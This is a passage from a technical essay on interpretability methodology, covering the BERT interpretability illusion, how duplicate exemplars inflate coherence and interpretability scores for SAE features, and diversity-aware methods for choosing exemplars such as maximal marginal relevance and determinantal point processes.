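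Exemplars can share a misleading property even when none of them are copies of each other. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that researchers too often assume, without checking, that individual examples faithfully represent what they illustrate. A year later, a team at Google Research published the best-known demonstration of this problem, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

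Researchers recorded the activations of the 768 neurons in BERT's final layer for 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly in each dataset. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset were about historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from the novels were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

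To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Each set held the top-ranked sentences for a neuron, the top-ranked sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons), or random sentences. Two people judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

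| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

When the annotators saw a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences, it appeared in an average of 6.8 of them, compared with about 5 in the random sets. The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they usually changed from one dataset to another. The average of 2.5 patterns per neuron seems to be based on few neurons. The published counts for the four datasets add up to 25 neuron sets, five of them from Quora.

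The result for random directions is the most worrying. There is no particular reason to think BERT uses an arbitrary mixture of neurons to represent anything, yet the sentences that activated such a mixture most strongly looked as coherent as a real neuron's. Ten coherent top sentences are evidently poor evidence that the model uses a direction to represent anything.

The paper proposes three causes, one of which is that each dataset covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could use BERT's activations to tell with high accuracy which of the four datasets a sentence came from, so the top sentences from different datasets come from different regions of the space of possible activations.

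Another cause is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences about similar things. The sentences in a dataset that activate a neuron most strongly often lie close together, so they tend to share a subject whatever the neuron detects. To check this, the team compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more than twice as much for neurons with a visible pattern as for neurons without one.

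Finally, people see patterns too readily. In 52% of the random sets, at least one annotator saw a pattern. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40 sets.

The neurons did still track consistent patterns within each dataset. The team divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. But only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, so much of what a neuron seems to track in one dataset is specific to that dataset.

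This problem is wider than duplication, because the songs questions were different questions about different songs, and no deduplication method would remove them. The team did find that the same unusual sentences recurred across many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 of them. The 7,680 places in the Quora top tens held only 4,551 different sentences, and the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of the places. The illusion remained when the team removed that 1%, and then the most unusual 10%.

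The study covered only BERT, mainly its last layer, and examined neurons instead of SAE features. SAE training pushes each feature to activate on few inputs, which may make this kind of illusion less common, but the BERT results do not show whether it does.

### Does a mixed corpus solve the problem?

An obvious response is to search a corpus that contains many kinds of text. Neo and colleagues rely on such a corpus in their work on GPT-2 and Pythia. They studied neurons that help the model predict one particular word, such as "go", and searched 10,000 prompts from the Pile for the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. The Pile combines many smaller collections, including code, books and academic papers, so they counted how many of these collections each neuron's 20 prompts came from.

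Each of the 50 sets drew on more than one collection, most commonly four, and 36 drew on at least four. Neo and colleagues argue that a pattern that holds across varied sources is more meaningful than one found in a single dataset. They add that the neurons they studied are less likely to change meaning anyway, since each is tied to one word.

The check takes little work and is worth copying, but it is weak. A set with 19 prompts from one collection and one from another counts as having two collections. The ten legal exemplars would count as having three if each notice came from a different collection, despite the seven copies. The counts also have no baseline, such as the number of collections among 20 random prompts. As Neo and colleagues acknowledge, the illusion could still arise if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text, because the top prompts would then all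 be of that kind.

The BERT study suggests that this could happen often. For each neuron, it compared the range of the top ten activations in one dataset with the range in another, and only 38% of these comparisons overlapped. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than all of those from the other. Pooling those two datasets would have produced a top ten from just one of them, hiding the pattern in the other. It is safer to make a separate list for each source and check whether the same description fits them all.

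## Do coherence and interpretability scores reward repetition?

Researchers use scores to compare SAEs and to choose which features to examine more closely. A *coherence score* measures how similar a feature's activating inputs are to one another. An *interpretability score*, such as detection or fuzzing, measures how well a description of the feature predicts its activations. Copies of an input raise a coherence score directly because they are as similar as inputs can be. They can raise an interpretability score too, mainly when they also appear among the test passages.

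### How to measure redundancy

The simplest measure is the *mean pairwise similarity*, which compares every exemplar with every other and averages the results:

mean similarity = (sum of sᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of exemplars i and j. It is usually the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Take the ten legal notices from the last section, and suppose that copies of one notice have a similarity of 1 while different notices have a similarity of 0.3. Of the 45 pairs, 22 match two copies and 23 match different notices, so the mean is

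(22 × 1 + 23 × 0.3) / 45 ≈ 0.64

After deduplication, three notices remain and the mean drops to 0.3, although the feature has not changed at all.

The *effective number* of distinct items is easier to interpret. If pᵢ is the share of the set that consists of copies of text i, the effective number is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The notices have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives N ≈ 2.2, so the ten exemplars are about as varied as 2.2 equally common texts. Ecologists use the same formula for species, and it gives a forest of oaks with a single birch a value barely above one.

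This formula needs a decision about which exemplars are copies, and it treats the three notices as having nothing in common. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that needs only the similarities. Put them in an n × n table, divide every entry by n, and compute the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which are n numbers that add up to 1. The *Vendi score* is then

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

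The Vendi score runs from 1, when all n items in a set are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar. According to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025), a set with a score of v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar items. If different texts had a similarity of 0 instead of 0.3, the Vendi score would equal the effective number.

| Measure | Ten notices, three of them distinct | After deduplication | Ten different texts, all with similarity 0.64 |
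|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Effective number | 2.2 | 3 | 10 |
| Vendi score | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The last column shows the main weakness of the mean. Ten different texts on one topic can have the same mean similarity as a set made up largely of copies, even though they contain much more evidence. The Vendi score distinguishes the two cases, but it depends on a similarity function that the user chooses, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes explicit. For instance, a function that responds mainly to topic will miss differences in grammar.

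*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 diversity measures by changing one property of a dataset at a time. The properties are variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). In an exemplar set, extra copies of one notice reduce balance, a missing facet reduces variety, and a shared topic lowers disparity. Mean pairwise distance was the most commonly used measure, but several others beat it on all three properties, and one called Graph Entropy did best overall. The datasets had 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for sets of ten or twenty.

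### What coherence scores average over

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the *Monosemanticity Score* for features that respond to images. A separate image network turns each image into an embedding, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images n and m. The method rescales the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, which gives aₙ for image n, and it weights each pair by the product of the two activations:

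MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images in a large collection, and pairs that activate the feature strongly count most. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but that can't be how Pach and colleagues got their results. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly every image, so this would put its score close to 0, but they report scores as high as 1.00. They also describe the score as an average weighted by activation, which matches the version above.

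Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use a similar measure, the *C-Score*, to test a method that splits a polysemantic neuron into several units. It covers only the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. The embeddings come from the network under study, at the spot in each image where the unit is most active. If eᵢ is the embedding of image i, scaled to length 1, and wᵢ is its rescaled activation, then

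C = (‖Σ wᵢeᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢ²) / ((Σ wᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ²)

Expanding the squared length gives a term for every pair of images and a term wᵢ² for each image paired with itself. Subtracting Σ wᵢ² removes the self-pairs and leaves a weighted mean similarity over 4,950 pairs.

Now suppose that all 100 images are identical. Every eᵢ is the same vector e, which has length 1, so

‖Σ wᵢeᵢ‖² = (Σ wᵢ)² × ‖e‖² = (Σ wᵢ)²

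The numerator and denominator are then equal, so C = 1, the highest possible score. Bağcı and colleagues describe this case as "perfectly monosemantic". But a hundred copies of one photograph of a dog on a beach would fit a feature for dogs, sand, the sea or a certain shade of blue. They would also fit a polysemantic feature with one facet that activates more strongly than the others.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, do without embeddings. Their *Tversky Monosemanticity Score* describes each image by the set B of SAE features that are active on it, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. The similarity of images i and j is

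T = |Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| / (|Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| + α|Bᵢ \ Bⱼ| + β|Bⱼ \ Bᵢ|)

where Bᵢ \ Bⱼ contains the features active on i but not on j. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes T the Jaccard index that MinHash estimates. A feature's score is the average of T over as many as 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. Two copies of an image activate the same features, so they have T = 1.

None of these scores corrects for duplicates. Each excludes comparisons of an image with itself, but treats two copies of the same image like any other pair.

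### How much difference copies make

If c of the K images in a set are copies of one picture, they make up

c(c − 1) / (K(K − 1))

of the pairs, or roughly the square of their share of the images. Ten copies in a top 100 account for under 1% of the pairs, while 70 copies account for almost half. A few duplicates therefore hardly affect the C-Score.

ImageNet's validation set, from which Bağcı and colleagues take their top images, contains 34 photographs of one planetarium. If all 34 were in the top 100 for a dome feature, pairs of these photographs would make up 11% of all pairs. If those pairs had a similarity of 0.9 and all others had 0.5, the C-Score would rise from 0.50 to about 0.55. On the image model DINOv2, the units produced by DUNE averaged 0.65 and the original neurons 0.36, so duplicates are unlikely to explain that gap.

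Rare features are a bigger concern. If a feature activates on only two images, its Monosemanticity Score is the similarity of those two images, so the score is 1 if one is a copy of the other. In the widest SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained, which had 64 features per neuron, the best feature scored 1.00 at every layer tested. An average similarity that rounds to 1.00 is hard to reach without near-identical images, and Kisel and colleagues found 29 identical pairs in the validation set. Some of the perfect scores may come from features that activate on one such pair, though Pach and colleagues do not report which images produced them. The average score was not inflated in this way. At the last layer of one type of SAE, it fell from 0.23 with four features per neuron to 0.13 with 64.

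The choice of embedding network can matter far more than copies do. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.07 with the image network DINOv3 but 0.52 with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Similarly, in Pach and colleagues' results, neurons from the original model scored about 0.01 on average with DINOv2 embeddings and 0.48 with CLIP embeddings. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean considerable coherence or none, depending on the network. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses a relative of CLIP and treats higher scores as a sign of a more coherent concept. That is reasonable for ranking methods on one set of images with one network, but the scores mean little on their own.

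Coherence scores are also higher for narrow features, even when there are no duplicate images. In another experiment, Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals, arranging its features in nested groups so that the earliest ones had to capture the broadest patterns. The average score was 0.06 for the first three features and 0.24 for the last and most specialised group. A feature for birds may have as clear a meaning as a feature for one species of finch, but the pictures that activate it will be less alike. Removing duplicates would not correct this bias, because it comes from defining coherence as similarity.

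### Why agreement with people does not settle the matter

Pach and colleagues checked the Monosemanticity Score against human judgement on 1,000 pairs of features. They represented each feature by a grid of the 16 ImageNet training images that activated it most strongly. For each pair, three annotators chose the grid whose images seemed more alike and more clearly about a single thing, and the majority decided the answer. Seventy-one people took part through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

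The majority chose the feature with the higher score 79% of the time, assuming score gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Agreement was 56% for gaps below 0.1, barely better than chance, and above 93% for gaps over 0.8. This is good evidence that the score tracks what people see as similarity.

Agreement between annotators and the score can't show whether the images in a grid are similar because of the feature or because of how they were chosen. Suppose one grid has 16 photographs of the Buenos Aires planetarium and the other has 16 different domes. Annotators should choose the planetarium grid, and the score should be higher for it too, because its images are more alike. But the two features could respond to exactly the same things, with one activating slightly more strongly on that building. Annotators can't notice this because they never see the images further down the ranking. If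 anything, an error shared by the annotators and the score increases their agreement.

A fairer test would remove near-copies from both grids and ask new annotators the same question. If many answers changed, the original agreement would have depended on repetition. Pach and colleagues planned to release the grids and the annotators' answers, which should make the test fairly easy to run.

Language models that judge the same kind of grid have the same problem. Bağcı and colleagues had three models compare grids of nine top images and decide which was more coherent. A shared object, colour or texture counted as grounds for coherence, and nine copies of one image share all three. Their third measure is less exposed to this problem. It picks a single concept for each unit and tests how well that concept predicts the unit's activation on held-out images, including those that activate the unit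 weakly. DUNE came first on this measure too, but it led the runner-up by only 34.1% to 33.0%, compared with 64.9% to 56.9% on the C-Score.

A score can also agree with people about similarity and still be a poor guide to which features are easy to explain. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation scoring to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A language model wrote a description from captions of image patches, and a language model then used it to predict each patch's activation. They validated this score in their own user study. The score did not correlate with the Monosemanticity Score or the other standard measures they tried, and those measures did not correlate with one another either.

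### Interpretability scores for random networks

An interpretability score at least tests a description against new inputs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) investigated what a high score means by scoring SAE features from untrained language models.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

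- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input) left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers each time a token appeared, so that it could not recognise any word.

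Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, which is consistent with what Bricken and colleagues found earlier, that these scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

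A network with random weights can still produce features that are easy to describe because it processes the same token consistently. One feature from an untrained model activates on "papers". Its top three excerpts are about abrasive papers, a proofreading service, and a driver's licence and insurance, which have little in common except that word.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the *token entropy* of each feature. They added up the feature's activation on each distinct token in its top examples and divided by the total, which gives a share qₜ for token t. The token entropy is

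H = −Σ qₜ log qₜ

Token entropy is 0 if all of a feature's activation falls on one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. Features from the random models tended to have lower token entropy than those from the trained models. Entropy rose from early layers to later ones in the trained models but not in the random models. One would expect this rise if later features in the trained models depend less on particular words.

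In the random versions of the largest model, features with lower entropy tended to have higher fuzzing scores. The relation was weaker in the trained model, which also had some features with both high entropy and high scores. These features are the best candidates for abstract features that the explainer described well. The control had high entropy and low scores throughout, with no visible relation between the two.

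Token entropy measures a different kind of repetition from the Vendi score. The excerpts about "papers" have an entropy of 0 but are not redundant, since their contexts vary. The seven copies of the settlement notice are highly redundant, yet their token entropy is well above 0 because their activation is spread over "by" and several dates. Another feature from a random model shows both kinds of repetition. It activates on "tasks", and two of its top three excerpts come from nearly identical advertisements for the cryptocurrency Groestlcoin.

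### What a high average shows

One defence of the scores is that a feature that activates only on "papers" is easy to explain. A description that names the word is correct and predicts new activations, so it deserves a high score. On this view, the scores Heap and colleagues found for simple features are accurate, and the mistake is to take them as evidence that the features are sophisticated or that the model uses them.

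Researchers often use average scores to argue that an SAE has found the concepts a model works with. A random network has no such concepts, so if its features can match a trained model's average, the average does not show that an SAE has found abstract features. Heap and colleagues conclude roughly this and recommend random models as a routine baseline. They do not argue that SAEs on trained models find nothing interesting.

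Heap and colleagues' results are also limited evidence about redundancy, because they varied the network's weights, not the repetition in the exemplar sets. Low entropy correlates with high scores across features, but single-token features may score well because they are simple, however varied their excerpts are. Their simplicity does not always lead to high scores, though. One random-network feature activates on the fragment "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but the explainer missed the fragment and described common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts.

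Token entropy is also only a rough guide to abstraction. A feature for the names of months is simple but has fairly high entropy. The feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" depends on context, yet its entropy is low.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, but randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the direction of each feature had to stay close to its random starting point. The descriptions of its features had an average accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, so learning the directions freely added very little. In another version, fixed random weights largely determined which inputs activated each feature, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The near-tie in the first version therefore depends on the SAE being free to learn when its features activate.

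### Copies among the test passages

Repetition can raise an interpretability score more directly if the test passages come from the same repetitive list as the exemplars. Suppose an explainer sees the ten legal notices and describes the deadline feature as "deadlines for class-action claims". A scorer then applies this description to equal numbers of activating and random passages, and correctly rejects all the random ones. The accuracy depends on where the activating passages come from:

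| Source of activating test passages | Share about class actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a list with the same repetition as the exemplars | 70% | 85% |
| the same list with one copy of each notice | 33% | 67% |
| all passages that activate the feature | 2% (assumed) | 51% |

The description is equally bad in all three cases, but the copies make it look good. Cunningham and colleagues ran this risk because they took both their exemplars and their activating test passages from the top 20 fragments. Chiaburu and colleagues ran it too, because they wrote each description from five of a feature's top ten images and tested it on the other five, along with five random ones. Neither study measured how often test items were near-copies of the exemplars.

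For common features, sampling test passages from the whole range of activations, as Paulo and colleagues do, mostly prevents the test passages from duplicating the exemplars. For a feature that activates on only a few documents, every sample may still contain copies. The tools used to deduplicate an exemplar set can prevent this by grouping near-duplicates first. Each group then goes entirely to the exemplars or entirely to the test passages, so the scorer never tests a description on a copy of something the explainer saw.

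## How can a varied set be picked from real data?

Top-k selection judges every candidate separately. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the rule as a search for the set S of k texts with the highest total activation. In simpler notation, it maximises

total = Σ a(x)

where a(x) is the feature's activation on text x and the sum runs over the texts in S. Nothing in the sum depends on how the texts relate to one another, so a copy adds as much as a new example. The survey defends the rule on the grounds that a sparse feature should respond to only one pattern, which its strongest examples ought to show. The rule is still in regular use, and van der Ben and colleagues describe the ten strongest sentences as the standard choice.

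Any method that selects for variety has to accept some examples that activate the feature less strongly. If 20 copies of a notice fill the top of the ranking, their replacements will have weaker activations, and some weak activations are noise. Removing copies reduces activation strength only a little, but it doesn't select for differences among the remaining examples.

### Sampling by strength and by source

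A common alternative to top-k selection is to divide a feature's activations into bands by strength and sample from each band. There are two ways to draw the bands, and they give quite different sets.

Suppose a feature has 1,000 activations between 0 and 10, and 900 of them are below 2. *Quantile* bands hold equal numbers of activations. If the bands are quarters, every activation in the lowest three is below 2, and so are 150 of the 250 in the top quarter. Picking five examples at random from each quarter gives 18 activations below 2 on average, the same as a random sample of 20. Quantile bands only make the spread more even. Bands of equal width, such as 0 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 5, give strong activations a much larger share, because the same number of examples comes from each band, however few activations it holds.

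*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picks exemplars from several activation bands. It ranks documents by the feature's highest activation in each, sorts them into quantile bands, and adds a band of documents where the feature is inactive. It then samples ten documents across the bands and crops each to 20 tokens on either side of the strongest token. Because the bands contain documents instead of single activations, one long document can't supply several exemplars. The explainer sees the excerpts listed by band, so it can look for what changes as the activation falls. A language model then tests the description by reading it with 50 documents and predicting which band each document came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands.

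Band sampling takes little computation, though the program has to record activations across the whole range instead of only the strongest. Its main weakness is that it varies activation strength but not necessarily content. If a rare feature activates 40 times and 30 of those activations come from versions of one template, a set of 20 drawn from four quantile bands will contain about 15 of them. Common features are less at risk, but adding top examples to the bands, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does, can reintroduce copies, since those examples could all be the same text. That paper's search pool is also only about 500,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 50,000 would have about ten activations, or two or three per band.

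Another simple rule limits how many exemplars can come from one document, website or dataset. A program works down the ranking and skips any candidate whose source has reached its quota. With a quota of two per collection, ten exemplars from the Pile have to come from at least five of its collections. Neo and colleagues only counted the collections after the exemplars had been chosen. For photographs, the class label can serve as the source, so a quota of two per class would allow at most two of ImageNet's 34 pictures of the Buenos Aires planetarium.

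Quotas need only labels, so they take almost no computation. They don't help when copies carry different labels, as when many newspapers print the same agency report. They can also make a narrow feature look incoherent. If a feature activates strongly only on patents, a quota will limit the number of patents and fill the other places with weak and perhaps accidental activations on other text.

### Maximal marginal relevance

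Bands and quotas never compare the content of two examples. *Maximal marginal relevance*, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search and summarisation, does so directly. Adapted to exemplars, it starts with the strongest candidate and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest score:

score(x) = λ × a(x) − (1 − λ) × max s(x, y)

Here a(x) is the feature's activation on x, rescaled so that the strongest is 1, and s(x, y) is the similarity between x and an exemplar y already in the set. The rule uses only the similarity to the closest exemplar. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between activation and difference. At λ = 1 the rule is top-k selection, and at λ = 0 only difference matters after the first choice.

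Take five invented candidates for the deadline feature, from which a program has to choose three. Two versions of the settlement notice have a similarity of 1, and either has a similarity of 0.3 to the estate notice. Each of these legal notices has a similarity of 0.1 to a set of competition rules. The last candidate, a bus timetable, activates the feature weakly and has a similarity of 0.05 to everything else. With λ = 0.5, the scores are:

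| Candidate | Activation | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| settlement notice, 4 May | 1.00 | already chosen | already chosen |
| settlement notice, 11 May | 0.99 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| estate notice | 0.95 | 0.325 | **0.325** |
| competition rules | 0.80 | **0.350** | already chosen |
| bus timetable | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The competition rules, for example, score 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 for the second slot. The final set is one settlement notice, the competition rules and the estate notice. Top-k selection would have returned both settlement notices and the estate notice, so an explainer would have seen only legal texts.

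In this example, any λ between about 0.28 and 0.83 gives the same three exemplars. At λ = 0.9, the penalty for repetition is so small that the second settlement notice returns and the set is the same as top-k. At λ = 0.2, the timetable replaces the estate notice, though it may be among the candidates only because of noise. The safe range will differ between features, since it depends on how quickly activations fall and how similar the candidates are. Requiring a minimum activation would keep out candidates like the timetable at any λ.

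Selecting the exemplars takes little computation. Choosing 20 from 1,000 candidates takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons, because after each pick a program only has to compare the remaining candidates with the newest exemplar. Computing the embeddings takes more, since an SAE with 131,000 features and 100 candidates for each can require embedding up to 13.1 million excerpts.

The best evidence for the method comes from prompt construction. *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022) used it to choose worked examples for a language model's prompt, with similarity to the question in place of activation. With the text-similarity measure BERTScore, the method beat taking the most similar examples for almost all models on all three datasets. The method is therefore reasonable to try on features, but the tasks differ because a worked example has to help a model solve a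 problem, while an exemplar has to help an explainer rule out wrong descriptions.

### Covering the range of candidates

*Farthest-first selection* is maximal marginal relevance with λ = 0. After the first choice, it adds the candidate that is least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. Ghosh and colleagues used a version of this rule to choose SAE training data. The rule takes no more comparisons than maximal marginal relevance and never picks a copy while anything different is left. However, the most different candidates are often oddities, such as garbled text or accidental activations, so the rule needs a strict minimum activation.

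*k-medoids selection* looks for k real examples, called medoids, that between them represent all the candidates. It maximises

coverage = Σ max s(x, y)

where the sum runs over all candidates x, and the maximum is over the medoids y. A second copy of a medoid adds nothing, because the first already covers everything the second would. An isolated oddity adds little when there are hundreds of candidates, so k-medoids is less likely than farthest-first to pick one. For the same reason it can miss a rare facet. It also costs more. With 1,000 candidates there are 499,500 pairs to compare, and finding the best set exactly is usually impractical, so programs start with a guess and swap medoids until no swap helps.

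Picking exemplars that cover the candidates can give a different set from picking the most typical ones. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), which compares ways for people and neural networks to choose examples, illustrates this with mammals. A rule that ranks animals by their average similarity to all the others might choose dogs and cats, while one that requires every animal to be close to some example might choose otters and elephants. Ranking by typicality is especially unreliable when the candidates include copies. Among the ten legal notices from earlier sections, each settlement notice has an average similarity of 0.77 to the other nine, compared with 0.38 for the estate notices and 0.30 for the planning notice. The three most typical exemplars would therefore all be copies of the settlement notice.

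Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, proposed showing typical examples and exceptions separately. Their method first chooses *prototypes*, a small set whose distribution matches that of the data as closely as possible. It then looks for *criticisms*, examples that the prototypes represent badly, by computing a gap for each candidate:

gap(x) = (average similarity of x to all candidates) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

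A large positive gap means that many candidates resemble x but few prototypes do. The method picks criticisms with large gaps, positive or negative, and penalizes criticisms that resemble one another.

For the deadline feature, the prototypes might be legal notices and the criticisms a homework assignment and some competition rules. Labelling the two groups could help by showing that the description has to cover the criticisms too, which would make an explainer less likely to dismiss them as noise. But some criticisms really will be noise, and the labels would then draw attention to them. It also makes sense to remove copies before choosing prototypes, because copies count towards the distribution that the prototypes have to match.

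### Determinantal point processes

The methods above that add one example at a time may be unable to undo an early choice. A *determinantal point process* instead assigns a probability to every possible set, with higher probabilities for more varied sets. Gong, Grauman and colleagues (2014), in *Large-Margin Determinantal Point Processes*, describe its origins in quantum physics and apply it to summarising documents and videos, where a good summary must cover the source without repetition.

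Give each candidate a quality q, which for exemplars could be the rescaled activation, and make a table with the entries

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ × qⱼ × sᵢⱼ

The probability of a set is proportional to the *determinant* of the part of the table that belongs to its members. For two candidates, each with a similarity of 1 to itself, the determinant is

L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂² = q₁²q₂² − q₁²q₂²s² = q₁²q₂²(1 − s²)

If the two texts are copies, s = 1 and the probability is zero, however strongly they activate the feature. One settlement notice and the estate notice have a determinant of 0.95² × (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.82, while the settlement notice and the competition rules have 0.80² × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.63. The estate notice is the better choice because it activates the feature more strongly, which outweighs its greater similarity to the settlement notice. The best set of three contains all of these texts.

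| Method | Its three choices from the five candidates |
|---|---|
| top-k | both settlement notices, estate notice |
| maximal marginal relevance, λ = 0.5 | settlement notice, competition rules, estate notice |
| farthest-first | settlement notice, bus timetable, competition rules |
| k-medoids | settlement notice, competition rules, bus timetable |
| k-medoids, each candidate weighted by activation | settlement notice, estate notice, competition rules |
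| determinantal point process | settlement notice, estate notice, competition rules |

Only the two methods that ignore activation after choosing the candidates or the first exemplar pick the timetable. All the others except top-k agree with each other. A simple method may therefore be good enough, although five hand-made candidates can't show how often the methods would agree on real features.

Gong and colleagues note that finding the most probable set is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 exemplars from 1,000 candidates. Programs usually add one item at a time, which works decently in practice but has no guarantee in general. Adding items this way gives up part of the advantage over maximal marginal relevance.

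Gong and colleagues also found that a badly chosen similarity measure can make the selection much worse. They combined several measures and learned the weights from sets known to be good selections. Their training can penalise leaving out an important item more heavily than including an unnecessary one. This would suit exemplar sets, where a missing facet probably does more harm than one redundant example, but the training would need exemplar sets already known to lead to accurate descriptions.

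Determinantal point processes can also be used to choose the worked examples in a prompt. Ghosal, Pal and colleagues (2024) used one in *PROMPTREFINE*, for tasks in Indian languages with little online text. They report that a retriever trained only for relevance often picks nearly identical examples, much as top-k selection does, and they added the process to counter this. With one model, their system beat the previous best method by 8.26 points on a question-answering task. However, that earlier method also used a determinantal point process, and the new system added examples from related languages, so the gain is not evidence that diversity helps.

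Of the methods described so far, only band sampling and per-document limits are established in feature explanation. The others come from search, summarisation, prompt construction and general data analysis, and none of the feature-explanation pipelines in the preceding sections uses them to choose exemplars.

### What counts as different

Maximal marginal relevance, k-medoids and determinantal point processes all depend on a measure of similarity, which usually comes from an embedding. An embedding that responds mainly to topic would place a court notice and a homework assignment far apart, so a selection method would include both. One that responds mainly to tone might place the court notice and the competition rules so close together that the method would drop one. *What Makes a Good Example?* applies the same selection rules to representations from different networks to compare which examples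 count as typical or diverse under each.

The right embedding depends on which mistake the explainer is likely to make. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system that helps people check machine-written descriptions, distinguishes descriptions that miss a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending, from those that miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone. An embedding of topic should help with surface patterns, because it spreads the exemplars over many topics and makes a word ending that appears in all of them stand out. An embedding of wording should help with contexts, because it varies the words while the topic stays the same. Researchers rarely know in advance which kind of feature they have, so it may be worth making one set with each embedding and checking whether the descriptions agree.

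The amount of text embedded also affects which examples are treated as duplicates. If a program embeds only the active words, "by 4 May" and "by 30 September" look almost the same, and it may discard one even if the surrounding texts have nothing in common. If it embeds whole pages, it can miss a footer copied across otherwise different pages. Embedding the excerpt that the explainer will see is a sensible compromise.

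### Ranking by contribution instead of activation

All the methods so far use strong activation as a sign of a good example. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, question this assumption for image classifiers. They rank images by how much a feature contributed to the network's prediction, a quantity called *relevance*.

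To compute relevance, their method starts with the network's score for one class, such as "dog", and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Unit i therefore receives

Rᵢ = Σ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is its activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j, zⱼ is the total input to unit j, and the sum runs over all the units j that it feeds. The exemplars are the images for which the feature receives the most relevance.

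Ranking images by relevance can give a different order from ranking them by activation. Suppose a unit takes two features with activations x₁ and x₂, computes x₁ − x₂, and outputs zero if the result is negative. An image with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 12 activates both features strongly, but the unit outputs zero and passes no relevance back. An image with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 gives an output of 3, so the first feature can receive relevance. Ranking by activation puts the first image on top, even though neither feature affected anything through that unit.

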